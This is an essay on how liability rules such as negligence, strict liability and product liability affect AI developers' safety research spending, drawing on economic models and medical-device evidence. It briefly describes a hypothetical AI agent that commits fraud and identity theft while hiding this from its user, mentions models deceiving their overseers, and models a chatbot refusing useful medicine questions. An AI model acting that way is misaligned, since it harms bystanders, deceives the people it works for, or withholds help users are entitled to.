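# How Liability Rules Shape the Safety Research AI Developers Fund

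## Safety research and the legal rules that bear on it

Legal liability is the obligation to pay for harm one has caused. In the United States and other common-law countries, much of it comes from tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which covers almost every risky activity, including those involving new technologies. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can therefore be held liable even where no legislature has passed a law about AI. These companies also fund safety research, which studies how their systems could hurt people and how to prevent that harm.

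A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. It also has a reason to look careful, which often costs less than preventing injuries. And it may have a reason not to look for dangers, since a court could later hold its knowledge of them against it. Which reason is strongest depends a good deal on the legal rule.

Very little research directly measures how liability affects AI safety budgets. Developers seldom publish what they spend on each kind of safety work, the first major lawsuits over chatbots are only about two years old, and a company that tests more after a lawsuit may also be responding to regulators or customers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a long study of how American tort law applies to AI developers, suggests only that the industry takes some risks seriously "perhaps partly because of its exposure to tort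 liability." So the case that liability affects safety spending rests on economic theory, evidence from industries with a longer history in court, and a few early episodes in AI.

### One claim, from injury to payment

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. He follows the answer, mixes two chemicals that together give off a toxic gas, and spends a week in the hospital. He sues the developer, which makes him the plaintiff and the company the defendant.

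The ordinary claim is negligence, or fault-based liability, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The man must first show that the company owed him a duty. This is easy here because, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains, everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people whose bodies or property they foreseeably put at risk. If the company's AI sales agent had cheated him out of his savings instead, he might well recover nothing in negligence, because courts recognize a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional injury only in limited circumstances.

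Then he has to show breach, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. Jurors decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. Courts treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful and sometimes conclusive evidence of breach, and they weigh a company's departure from its industry's safety practices heavily. Under strict liability the man could skip this step, since the company would owe him money however careful it had been.

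He may also try product liability, the law on harm from defective products, which is partly strict liability and partly close to negligence. He has to show that the product was defective. Under one test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes plaintiffs making this argument in suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Under another test, jurors weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which is much like deciding whether the developer was negligent.

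Causation is harder to prove. Even if the man proves that the company skipped a round of testing, he still has to show that the testing would have caught the bad answer and that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace a path through the inside of an AI model from a missing test to a particular output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced similar problems before and have usually relaxed the requirement. When a manufacturer leaves a warning off a product, for instance, courts often presume that the user would have heeded one. Ramakrishnan adds that, in practice, a plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness gets some leeway on causation. If so, a document showing carelessness helps the plaintiff on both carelessness and causation.

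The plaintiff normally bears the burden of proof and must show that each of these points is more likely true than not. Legislatures and courts can ease this burden with a presumption, a rule that treats a point as proved unless the company disproves it.

A plaintiff can learn what an AI developer tested through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's internal documents, such as test results, emails, and minutes of launch meetings. Legal privilege protects some communications with lawyers and some work done for them, but a fact does not become privileged just because someone mentioned it to a lawyer.

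Most viable claims end in a settlement, and the rest can take years to reach a judgment. If the man wins, he gets compensation for his medical bills, lost wages and pain. He may also get punitive damages, which is money beyond his loss that punishes outrageous conduct such as ignoring a known danger. An internal test in which the chatbot gave the same drain advice would greatly strengthen the case for punitive damages, because it would show that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work finding that companies fear the reputational damage from a lawsuit more than the money they could lose.

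### What a safety budget can buy

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a vast number of numerical weights, which developers set by training the model on data rather than by hand. As a result, nobody can read through the model and see how it will behave, as a programmer can with conventional software. Much of safety research tries to work around this limitation.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including attempts to make it misbehave. OpenAI, for example, tests its models for biological risk. In February 2025 it reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point. Such tests improve safety only if the company acts on the results, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. In April 2026 Anthropic,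 another leading developer, held back a model because of its hacking abilities.

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by examining its internal workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity that accompany a particular concept or plan, then change those patterns to see whether the behavior changes too. They hope to learn why a model gives safe answers, and so whether it will keep giving them in situations nobody has tested. This goal is ambitious, and a company deciding whether to release a model next month will mostly rely on evaluations.

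Other research develops training methods that make the model itself safer. A developer might reward the model during training for refusing to explain how to make a weapon, or for steering a suicidal user toward help. When such a method works, the model gives dangerous answers less often.

Monitoring and incident study take place after a model's release. The company watches how people use the model for signs of misuse or distress, keeps logs, and investigates when something goes wrong. Several developers now run safeguards that detect signs of mental distress in users.

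Safety documentation includes system cards and safety cases. A system card is a published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one can do good because it forces somebody to notice when a claim lacks evidence. But a company can also produce shielding documentation, which is made mainly to help in court and does little or nothing to reduce harm. Outsiders often find it hard to tell the two apart, and a record's usefulness in court is little evidence of why the company made it. For example, when a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, the company's formal answer cited its published safety scorecard as a sign that it had tested the model thoroughly.

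### Four properties that decide what liability rewards

The same amount of money affects a company's legal position differently depending on which of these kinds of work it funds. Four properties account for most of the difference.

How strongly liability encourages a company to fund safety research depends partly on how much the research reduces harm the company would have to pay for. Preventing the drain accident counts, but preventing election interference mostly doesn't, because van der Merwe and colleagues are surely right that such harms rarely turn into the concrete injuries that tort law compensates. Nor does a company save much by preventing harm that victims can't trace. If a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

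Whether a court can see the work also affects which safety research developers fund. A court-visible precaution is a safety measure whose existence and quality a judge or jury can readily check. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts in negligence cases to look narrowly at whether a company used well-established safety practices. A developer can easily show a jury the result of a standard test with a pass mark, but would struggle to show the value of two years of interpretability work that produced only a partial answer, even if that work was the better use of the money.

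Safety research may also create evidence against the company. Ramakrishnan grants that a developer can cite its testing as proof of care, but says the record of that testing also "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys," since it can help to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also record how people use it, and those logs can become evidence too. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is riskier but leaves less evidence, because the victims of a cyberattack will have trouble showing which model the attackers used.

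Finally, safety research can have spillover, meaning benefits that go to competitors or the public rather than to the firm that paid for it. A developer that publishes a good interpretability method also makes its rivals' models safer, but it has no legal right to a share of the damages those rivals avoid. Fixing a flaw specific to its own chatbot has almost no spillover.

The table compares the five kinds of work on these properties. The entries are rough judgments based on how the work is usually done, and nobody has measured them.

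| Kind of work | Reduces harm the company would pay for | Visible to a court | Creates evidence against the company | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Only if the company acts on the results | High | High | Medium; others can reuse published tests |
| Interpretability | Uncertain, and mostly later | Low | Medium | High if published |
| Safer training methods | High when they work | Medium | Low to medium | High once rivals learn the method |
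| Monitoring and incident study | High for the company's own users | High | High | Low unless the company shares its findings |
| Documentation | Low by itself | Very high | Medium; it fixes what the company knew and when | Medium if published |

Interpretability research is a poor investment here, at least for a company that considers only its legal bills. Yet Weil lists it among the things that liability would push developers to fund. This conflicts with the point above less than it seems to, because Weil has strict liability in mind. Under that rule, a company pays however careful it was, so it gains nothing by making its precautions visible to a jury. Interpretability's low visibility is then not much of a handicap, though the spillover problem remains.

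### The rules in December 2026

Negligence is the default form of tort liability for AI developers in the United States and, in Ramakrishnan's reading of existing law, the only one that clearly applies to them. It can even cover a company that lets thieves steal a dangerous model, or one whose model does damage while only its own staff are using it. The details vary because each state has its own tort law.

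Product liability may also apply to AI, but the law is unsettled. It covers only products that somebody sells or distributes, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The best-known ruling on AI came from a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's death, and the judge held that a chatbot app was a product to the extent that her claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The judge was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

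In October 2026, OpenAI was still arguing in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Further rulings may come from San Francisco, where a court has coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A developer that wins this argument can still be found negligent. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which the California court declined to extend product liability to the platforms, but the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.

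Strict liability for AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes storing explosives in populated areas, remains a proposal, and courts are reluctant to expand the category. State legislatures have made narrower changes. California, for example, no longer lets defendants avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and it allows people to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

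The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and includes software in its definition of a product, according to a European Parliament summary. It also makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Many accounts use the directive's original wording, "after 9 December," but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) made the start date a day earlier.

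The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialist and Green members want a new liability act, and one Green member wants it to cover the testing and development of AI as well as the finished product. The center-right says the AI Act, the EU's existing AI safety regulation, is enough.

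## Strict liability and the reward for reducing harm

Strict liability is the easiest rule to analyze, because a company doesn't have to guess how a jury will judge its conduct. The standard analysis is economist Steven Shavell's 1980 article "Strict Liability versus Negligence."

### What a company spends when it pays for all the harm

Suppose a company spends x dollars on care, meaning anything that makes an accident less likely. The accident would do H dollars of harm, and p(x) is the chance that it happens when the company has spent x. More spending lowers the chance, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Under strict liability the company pays for its care and also for the accident if there is one, so its average cost is

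x + p(x)H

The company wants to make this sum as small as possible. One more dollar of care adds a dollar to the first term and takes −p′(x)H off the second, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance changes as spending rises. (The rate is negative, hence the minus sign.) So the company keeps spending while an extra dollar saves more than a dollar of expected harm, and it stops when

−p′(x)H = 1

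If an accident would cause $400 million of harm, for example, spending another $1 million on care is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 0.25 percentage points.

A government trying to minimize the combined cost of accidents and prevention would choose the same amount of care as a company under strict liability. Someone bears the expected loss, p(x)H, under any liability rule, and strict liability moves it from the victims to the company that can prevent it. A company that paid for none of the harm would have no legal reason to spend anything on prevention.

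The company can also reduce its payments by deploying less. Even with the ideal amount of care some risk remains, and a strictly liable company pays for that too. It will therefore skip a release that would bring in $2 million and carry $3 million of expected harm. (Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far negligence has the same effect.)

In this model, safety research is a form of care that lasts. A company that hires people to review a chatbot's answers has to pay them every year, but it pays for a research result once, and the result may make every later model safer. A method that lowers the annual chance of a $400 million accident by one percentage point is worth up to $4 million a year to the company, or up to $20 million if it works for five years, before discounting the later years' savings. The company can't know in advance how long the method will last, since a new way of building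 models could make it useless.

### An illustrative developer

In a hypothetical example, a developer's system has a 10% chance each year of causing $400 million of harm. The developer can fund one of three safety projects. An evaluation suite costs $5 million and lowers the chance to 8%, because the developer fixes some of the problems the suite reveals. An interpretability project also costs $5 million and lowers the chance to 6%. A records package costs $1 million and produces well-organized files about the developer's safety process, but leaves the chance at 10%.

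| Project | Cost | Yearly chance of harm | Expected payment to victims | Total private cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10% | $40m | $40m |
| Evaluation suite | $5m | 8% | $32m | $37m |
| Interpretability | $5m | 6% | $24m | $29m |
| Records package | $1m | 10% | $40m | $41m |

Under strict liability, the developer picks interpretability, which costs $5 million and reduces expected payments by $16 million. The records package is worse than doing nothing, since looking careful doesn't reduce what the developer owes.

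The developer chooses interpretability here only because of the numbers assumed in the example. If the evaluation suite lowered the chance to 6% and interpretability only to 8%, the developer would buy the evaluation suite. Research can also fail. Suppose the interpretability project either lowers the chance to 6% or achieves nothing. Then it is better than the evaluation suite only if it is more than 50% likely to succeed, and better than doing nothing only if it is more than about 31% likely to succeed. Strict liability gives a developer that doubts interpretability no reason to fund it, so the developer will spend its money elsewhere.

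Records can also be useful under strict liability, because a company can still dispute whether its system caused the harm and how large the loss was. In the example, the package doesn't help with these disputes. If it did, it would pay for itself if it lowered expected payments by more than 2.5%.

The results also depend on three conditions that often fail in practice: victims can trace the harm to the developer, the developer has enough money to pay, and damages equal the harm. A company with $100 million, for example, can't pay $400 million in damages. Suppose courts award only half of the loss, perhaps because much of it is financial or emotional. The developer's total cost is then $20 million if it does nothing, $21 million with the evaluation suite and $17 million with interpretability. The evaluation suite no longer pays for itself, even though it still prevents $8 million of expected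 harm for $5 million. If courts award only a quarter of the loss, the developer's total cost is lowest when it funds nothing.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the central problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is that developers create risks that other people bear. The textbook solution is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. A tax does this well for carbon emissions, because emissions are easy to measure and a particular flood can't be traced to a particular power plant. By contrast, Weil thinks it is very hard to estimate in advance how much danger a given AI model adds, but often possible to trace an injury to a system after it happens, so the law should charge developers after the harm occurs.

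One advantage of liability is that it charges developers after harm occurs, so nobody has to settle first how dangerous AI is. Experts disagree enormously about this, and a regulator writing rules now must pick a side. Weil points out that the amount developers pay under liability grows with the injuries that actually occur. A developer that thinks the danger is small can go ahead, but pays if it is wrong.

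Weil also stresses harm to third parties. Users who get hurt can switch to a competitor, so the developer has some reason to protect them even without a lawsuit, but bystanders can't put that pressure on the developer. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The victims might lose a negligence case because they couldn't identify a precaution that would have prevented the theft. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it. The bill would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

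The most important argument for research budgets is that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for safety methods that don't exist yet, because they have to pay for the harm even if they followed existing practices. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Regulators are good at making companies adopt practices that already work, and Weil expects negligence liability to require little more than that.

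The x + p(x)H model supports this argument, because the developer saves money whenever the chance of harm falls, whatever method lowered it. But the savings come only from harm the developer expects to pay for. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary injuries might do little to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate, but sees no strong reason to expect this. That may be too optimistic, because a filter that catches wrong advice about medicines does nothing to stop a model from deceiving the people overseeing it, and a developer facing hundreds of claims over wrong advice will probably pay for the filter first. Weil would use punitive damages to close some of this gap, and would have governments fund safety research that benefits everyone.

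### Benefits the developer cannot collect

Ramakrishnan objects that AI developers can't collect payment for all the good their systems do, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they will hold back things that people need. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns enough from it to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Another might make sending email so efficient that a criminal uses it to spread malicious software. Strict liability for every kind of misuse would make the developer pay in both cases, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject that result.

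The objection applies when the expected harm is larger than the developer's profit before liability but smaller than the benefit to everyone combined. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of common medicines. The developer earns $3 million a year from this, and users get another $10 million of benefit they don't pay for. Some people use the answers to hurt themselves, causing $6 million of expected harm. Society comes out $7 million ahead, but a strictly liable developer would lose $3 million by answering, so it trains the chatbot to refuse these questions.

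Weil answers that governments should subsidize the kinds of AI development that have these wider benefits. Shavell's 2018 article, which Ramakrishnan quotes, similarly recommends combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy won't change decisions about particular features, and this seems right. If the developer above received a $20 million grant, it would still refuse questions about medicines, because answering them would still lose $3 million. Only a payment for answering those questions would change its decision, and a government would have to design such payments for a vast range of uses that nobody can predict.

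Some evidence comes from outside AI. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven useful products such as vaccines off the market, and cites the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished after legislation shielded manufacturers. But vaccines are an unusually favorable case for the objection, because they protect many people who never take them.

Strict liability could either increase or reduce safety research. Refusing to answer is an easy way to prevent harm, and a developer whose chatbot refuses has less need to learn how it could answer safely. But if $1 million a year of research would cut the expected harm from $6 million to $1 million, the developer would make $1 million a year by funding the research and keeping the feature. Weil says liability mostly leads developers to take such opportunities where they exist, so the argument depends on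 their being fairly common. Nobody has measured how common they are. They are probably scarcer where the same answer helps a nurse and endangers a suicidal teenager, because the developer must tell the two users apart.

A narrower strict liability rule avoids much of the problem. Ramakrishnan accepts that the objection largely doesn't apply to strict liability for clear malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, because a malfunction that egregious is strong evidence of carelessness and has no benefits that anyone would miss. Weil's Rhode Island bill is also narrow. It wouldn't make the developer pay for harm from the malicious software, since the criminal who used the email tool intended that harm.

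Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities is harder. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously surely qualifies, but Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, which defenders need as much as attackers do. The sensible way to decide is to weigh the risks of releasing the capability against the reasons for releasing it, which is more or less how a court would decide whether the release was negligent.

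### When the developer sells to other companies

The cases so far involve a developer that deals directly with the public, but often there is another company between them. For example, a travel agency might buy access to a model and use it to answer customers' questions about cancellations, and the model might give them bad legal advice.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one model provider sells to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access and does some safety work of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider still spends money on safety because firms will pay more for a safer model that saves them money. But the provider gets only part of this saving through the fee,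 so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

In an appendix, Tsoy also makes the provider liable and finds that the effect depends largely on where that liability comes from. If the law only moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and everyone's profits stay the same. The provider raises its fees to cover its new costs, and the firms can afford the higher fees because they pay less for accidents.

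New liability, such as liability for losses that victims used to bear themselves, is different. Making the provider pay for accidents that safety work can prevent gives it a reason to do more of that work. If no amount of safety work would prevent the accidents, the added liability only makes the product less profitable, so everyone has less reason to invest in it. In Tsoy's equations, safety spending tends to rise and fall with the preventable accident cost per unit sold, multiplied by the gap between the most a customer would pay and the costs that safety work can't reduce.

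Suppose the preventable cost is 2 cents and the gap is 50 cents. A law that adds 1 cent of preventable cost and 5 cents of unpreventable cost raises the product of the preventable cost and the gap by 35%, from 100 (2 × 50) to 135 (3 × 45). If the law adds 1 cent of preventable cost and 20 cents of unpreventable cost, the product falls by 10%, to 90 (3 × 30). So strict liability could reduce safety spending if nobody knows how to prevent most of the accidents it covers. Tsoy's analysis considers only everyday errors that more safety training can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

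The law could also hold the AI's user liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional, such as a doctor, who asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is a good idea. Sometimes the system hallucinates: it gives a plausible answer based on false information, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check the answer, which exposes some of the hallucinations. A doctor who is liable for the harm checks exactly when checking is worth the cost. But the developer then spends nothing on making the system more accurate, because doctors can't see how accurate it is before they buy and so won't pay extra for accuracy.

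If the developer is liable instead, it does invest in accuracy, but doctors no longer check the right amount. They may check too little, as one would usually expect, but De Chiara and colleagues find that they can also check too much. The researchers conclude that making the user liable is better only when it is critical to get users to check the AI's output, and they keep this conclusion in a 2026 version of the paper. As AI systems become more accurate, checking matters less, so the case for making the developer liable gets stronger.

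This differs from Tsoy's finding that moving liability between companies changes only the fees, because the buyers know different things. When they negotiate, Tsoy's firms know how much the provider spent on safety, while the doctors don't. If buyers could see how safe a model was, for instance from evaluations they trusted, the developer could charge more for a safer one and would have a reason to invest in safety even if only its customers were liable. Real buyers are probably somewhere in between, since they can read published test results but can't easily check them.

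Companies can also move liability by contract. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who face copyright lawsuits over what its AI software produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise could encourage people to use the software and also commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

### New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 would enact a broad version of strict liability. Companies that provide chatbots would have a duty to ensure that the chatbots don't injure users, and they could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill covers both companion chatbots and general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Injured users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs, and companies could face a $5,000 penalty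 for each violation of the bill's specific requirements.

Three members introduced the bill in the New Jersey Assembly on October 5, 2026. The public safety committee advanced it on October 19 by a vote of 5–1–1, and in mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee. It still has to pass the full Assembly and the Senate and then go to the governor. The text follows the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) developed with two other advocacy groups. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, also a bill, contains almost the same duty and expressly treats chatbots as products for strict liability purposes.

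For the illustrative developer, a rule like New Jersey's would make interpretability the best project and the records package a waste of money, as long as the people hurt were its users. But good records could be quite valuable under another New Jersey bill, A5090, which would fine AI companies $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain harmful conduct. Giella reports that companies could defend themselves by showing they had made reasonable efforts.

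The duty in A5607 protects users, which is an odd fit with Weil's argument because the market protects bystanders least. The bill would give a developer more reason to study how its chatbot treats a distressed user than how a criminal might use it to harm someone else.

The bill also applies to businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available. If Tsoy is right, it matters little for safety which of these companies victims sue, because the companies will adjust their fees. The bill could increase safety spending by covering injuries for which users currently can't recover because they can't prove carelessness. Its other provisions may make some research harder. Developers use chat logs to study how their systems fail, and the bill would restrict the use of these logs for training and generally limit companies to keeping them for two years.

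## Product liability and research in medical devices and manufacturing

A company that has to pay for harm may study how to prevent it, or may stop selling whatever causes it. Economists have looked for evidence of both responses, mostly in medical devices. Injured patients often sue device companies, and the patent office and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether most riskier devices can be sold, keep detailed records of what those companies invent and sell. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have done much of the best work.

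### How research changes as the legal bill grows

The oldest of the main studies, *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s to see whether those with higher liability costs also did more research and development (R&D). Viscusi and Moore estimated that, at average liability costs, liability raised R&D intensity, meaning R&D relative to the size of the business, by 15%. At very high costs, the effect turned negative. Liability affected research on products more than research on production processes, which makes sense because many lawsuits challenge a product's design.

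The illustrative developer would follow the same pattern under strict liability. It would fund interpretability if an accident cost it $400 million in damages, but would fund nothing if an accident cost it $100 million. If an accident cost it $1 billion, it would owe an average of $60 million a year even with the interpretability project. If its system earned $50 million a year before the costs of accidents and safety work, the developer would then withdraw the system and fund no research.

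The main weakness of Viscusi and Moore's study is that it compares different companies at roughly the same time, so it can't easily separate cause from effect. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), Viscusi acknowledges this problem and reports that industries with fast technological change had higher liability costs, so perhaps inventive companies get sued more. R&D also includes much work unrelated to safety. Viscusi is fairly pessimistic about liability overall, partly because Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that accidental deaths fell in states that limited it.

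Changes in state law allow a better comparison because only some states changed their rules. Many states cap what malpractice victims can receive for pain and suffering, which lowers doctors' liability. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that limits on healthcare providers' liability reduced medical device patenting. In one 2016 draft they estimated that caps reduced it by roughly 14%, and in another they traced most of the effect to inventors in the states that passed the reforms. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make lawsuits less likely, so protecting doctors shrinks the market for those devices.

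The reforms had the largest effect in fields where malpractice claims were most likely, which is consistent with this explanation. They had no apparent effect on the number of inventions of the highest or lowest quality, so the fear of lawsuits seems to have produced useful improvements more than breakthroughs. But the study counts all device patents, not only those that made patients safer. It also concerns the liability of buyers, which encourages safety research only if buyers can tell which products are safer, and the doctors in De Chiara and colleagues' model of AI advice can't.

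### Suppliers that stopped selling

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints in the United States. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990 after many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which still had money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, compared with total revenue of a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants.

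Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this episode to measure the effects of a sudden rise in suppliers' legal risk. According to their 2019 draft, DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers, and other large suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and most often cited fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the rest wanted implant makers to promise to cover their legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so.

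A simple model in the draft illustrates why a supplier might leave the market rather than raise its prices. The maximum that implant makers would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each unit sold to them brings the supplier an expected legal cost of l. The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, at which a share (1 − l)/2 of implant makers buy. Half of them buy if there is no legal cost, and a quarter buy if l is 0.5. Once l reaches 1, the supplier cannot make a profit at any price an implant maker would pay.

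The supplier also sells to other industries, which together are θ times as large as the implant market and earn it θ/4. It never earns more than 1/4 from implants, so if θ is large, losing the implant market barely changes its incentive to invent new materials.

In Tsoy's model of AI providers, by contrast, a provider that takes on its customers' liability raises its fees and keeps supplying them. DuPont would have had to raise its price roughly ten-thousandfold to cover what the jaw lawsuits cost it. Patients might have paid a few hundred dollars more for a new jaw joint, but DuPont and its customers would first have had to agree on how dangerous each implant was. Customers could also have avoided the higher price by buying the same polymer from a wholesaler.

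To measure the effect on research, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could have discouraged research directly. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. FDA applications for the riskiest class of implants fell by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. Polymer patenting did not change significantly, even at DuPont. The lawsuits against DuPont therefore reduced research mainly at other companies, whose products were not involved in those lawsuits.

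The loss of suppliers probably explains much of the fall in patenting, though implant makers may also have feared being sued themselves, or patients may have wanted fewer implants. Patenting by American companies fell more than patenting by foreign ones, which sold in the same American market but could more easily buy materials abroad. Hospital records also show no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures.

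The study's main limitation is that it doesn't show whether patients ended up better or worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have provided at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits, but this estimate doesn't fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused.

In August 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring the suppliers back. Under the act, a supplier can get out of an implant lawsuit early if it took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material wasn't defective. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. It didn't rise above its old level relative to other devices, which suggests the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. The evidence that the act caused the recovery is only suggestive, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and materials.

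Congress had already shielded the makers of certain childhood vaccines with a 1986 law that set up a fund to compensate injured children without a finding of fault. The economist Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied this law and two other policies, a recommendation that all infants get the hepatitis B vaccine and a decision that Medicare would pay for flu shots. According to Galasso and Luo's summary, the three policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. This supports the view that companies do more research when they expect to earn more from it, but it is weaker evidence about liability because two of the three policies raised demand without changing liability.

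### What device makers do while patients are suing them

DuPont was an unusual defendant because it hadn't made the product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) examines lawsuits against manufacturers. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 across about 2,000 product categories, such as a particular type of hip implant. They matched these records to 37 mass litigations, in which federal courts group similar cases. The litigations included more than 215,000 cases against 16 of the companies.

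In years without active litigation, a company had a 37% chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new device in one of the affected categories. During litigation the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40%. Rivals that sold the same type of device but weren't defendants also applied less often, by about 6 points. The slowdown didn't spread to other types of device, and it ended about two years after the litigation did. The companies kept filing patents throughout.

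In theory, a lawsuit could just as easily speed up new products, because a safer device would help a company escape its legal problems. Galasso and Luo give a condition for this. Suppose n customers might buy the device. After the lawsuit each would pay Δ less for the old version, and each who uses it has a chance ρ of joining the litigation at a cost of L to the company. If developing a safer version costs R, the lawsuit speeds up its introduction when

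n(Δ + ρL) > R

If each of a device's 100,000 customers would pay $200 less for it and has a 1% chance of bringing a $50,000 claim, the company can expect to lose $70 million in revenue and claims. If it could develop a safer device for less than that, it should hurry to replace the old one.

The companies in the study mostly slowed down instead. High development costs could be one reason, but the timing suggests that companies were also waiting for their cases to end. The number of applications dropped quickly, stayed low during the litigation, and recovered only once it was over, whether that took four years or ten. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that one worry was that plaintiffs would use a redesign as evidence that the original device was defective.

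Patients don't sue at random, so something else could have caused both the lawsuits and the slowdown. Galasso and Luo checked for this in two ways. The first check used 5.8 million reports of device problems that the FDA collected between 1999 and 2019 but didn't make public. Public reports made lawsuits more likely and hidden ones didn't, so devices with similar numbers of problems faced different amounts of litigation depending on how many of their reports were hidden. The second check used *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision that blocked many lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review.

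Both checks confirmed that litigation reduces new products. But they are much less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because taken literally they imply that litigation lowers the chance of an application by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The 40% figure from the simpler comparison is more believable.

### How to tell whether research is about safety

The same study offers the closest thing to direct evidence on whether liability changes the kind of research companies do. Galasso and Luo measured safety in two ways.

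For the first, they took the devices that each company introduced in a given year, counted later reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and calculated what share of the reports involved an injury or death. This share was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation than for devices introduced before it, and 47 points lower for devices introduced afterward. The total number of serious reports also fell.

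These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear because nobody knows how many patients used each device. A company could get fewer reports simply because it sold fewer devices. The share of serious reports avoids that problem, but it can fall even when more people get hurt. If malfunction reports rise from 100 to 200 while injuries rise from 50 to 60, the serious share falls from 33% to 23%. Doctors may also have stopped using devices from a troubled category on their sickest patients.

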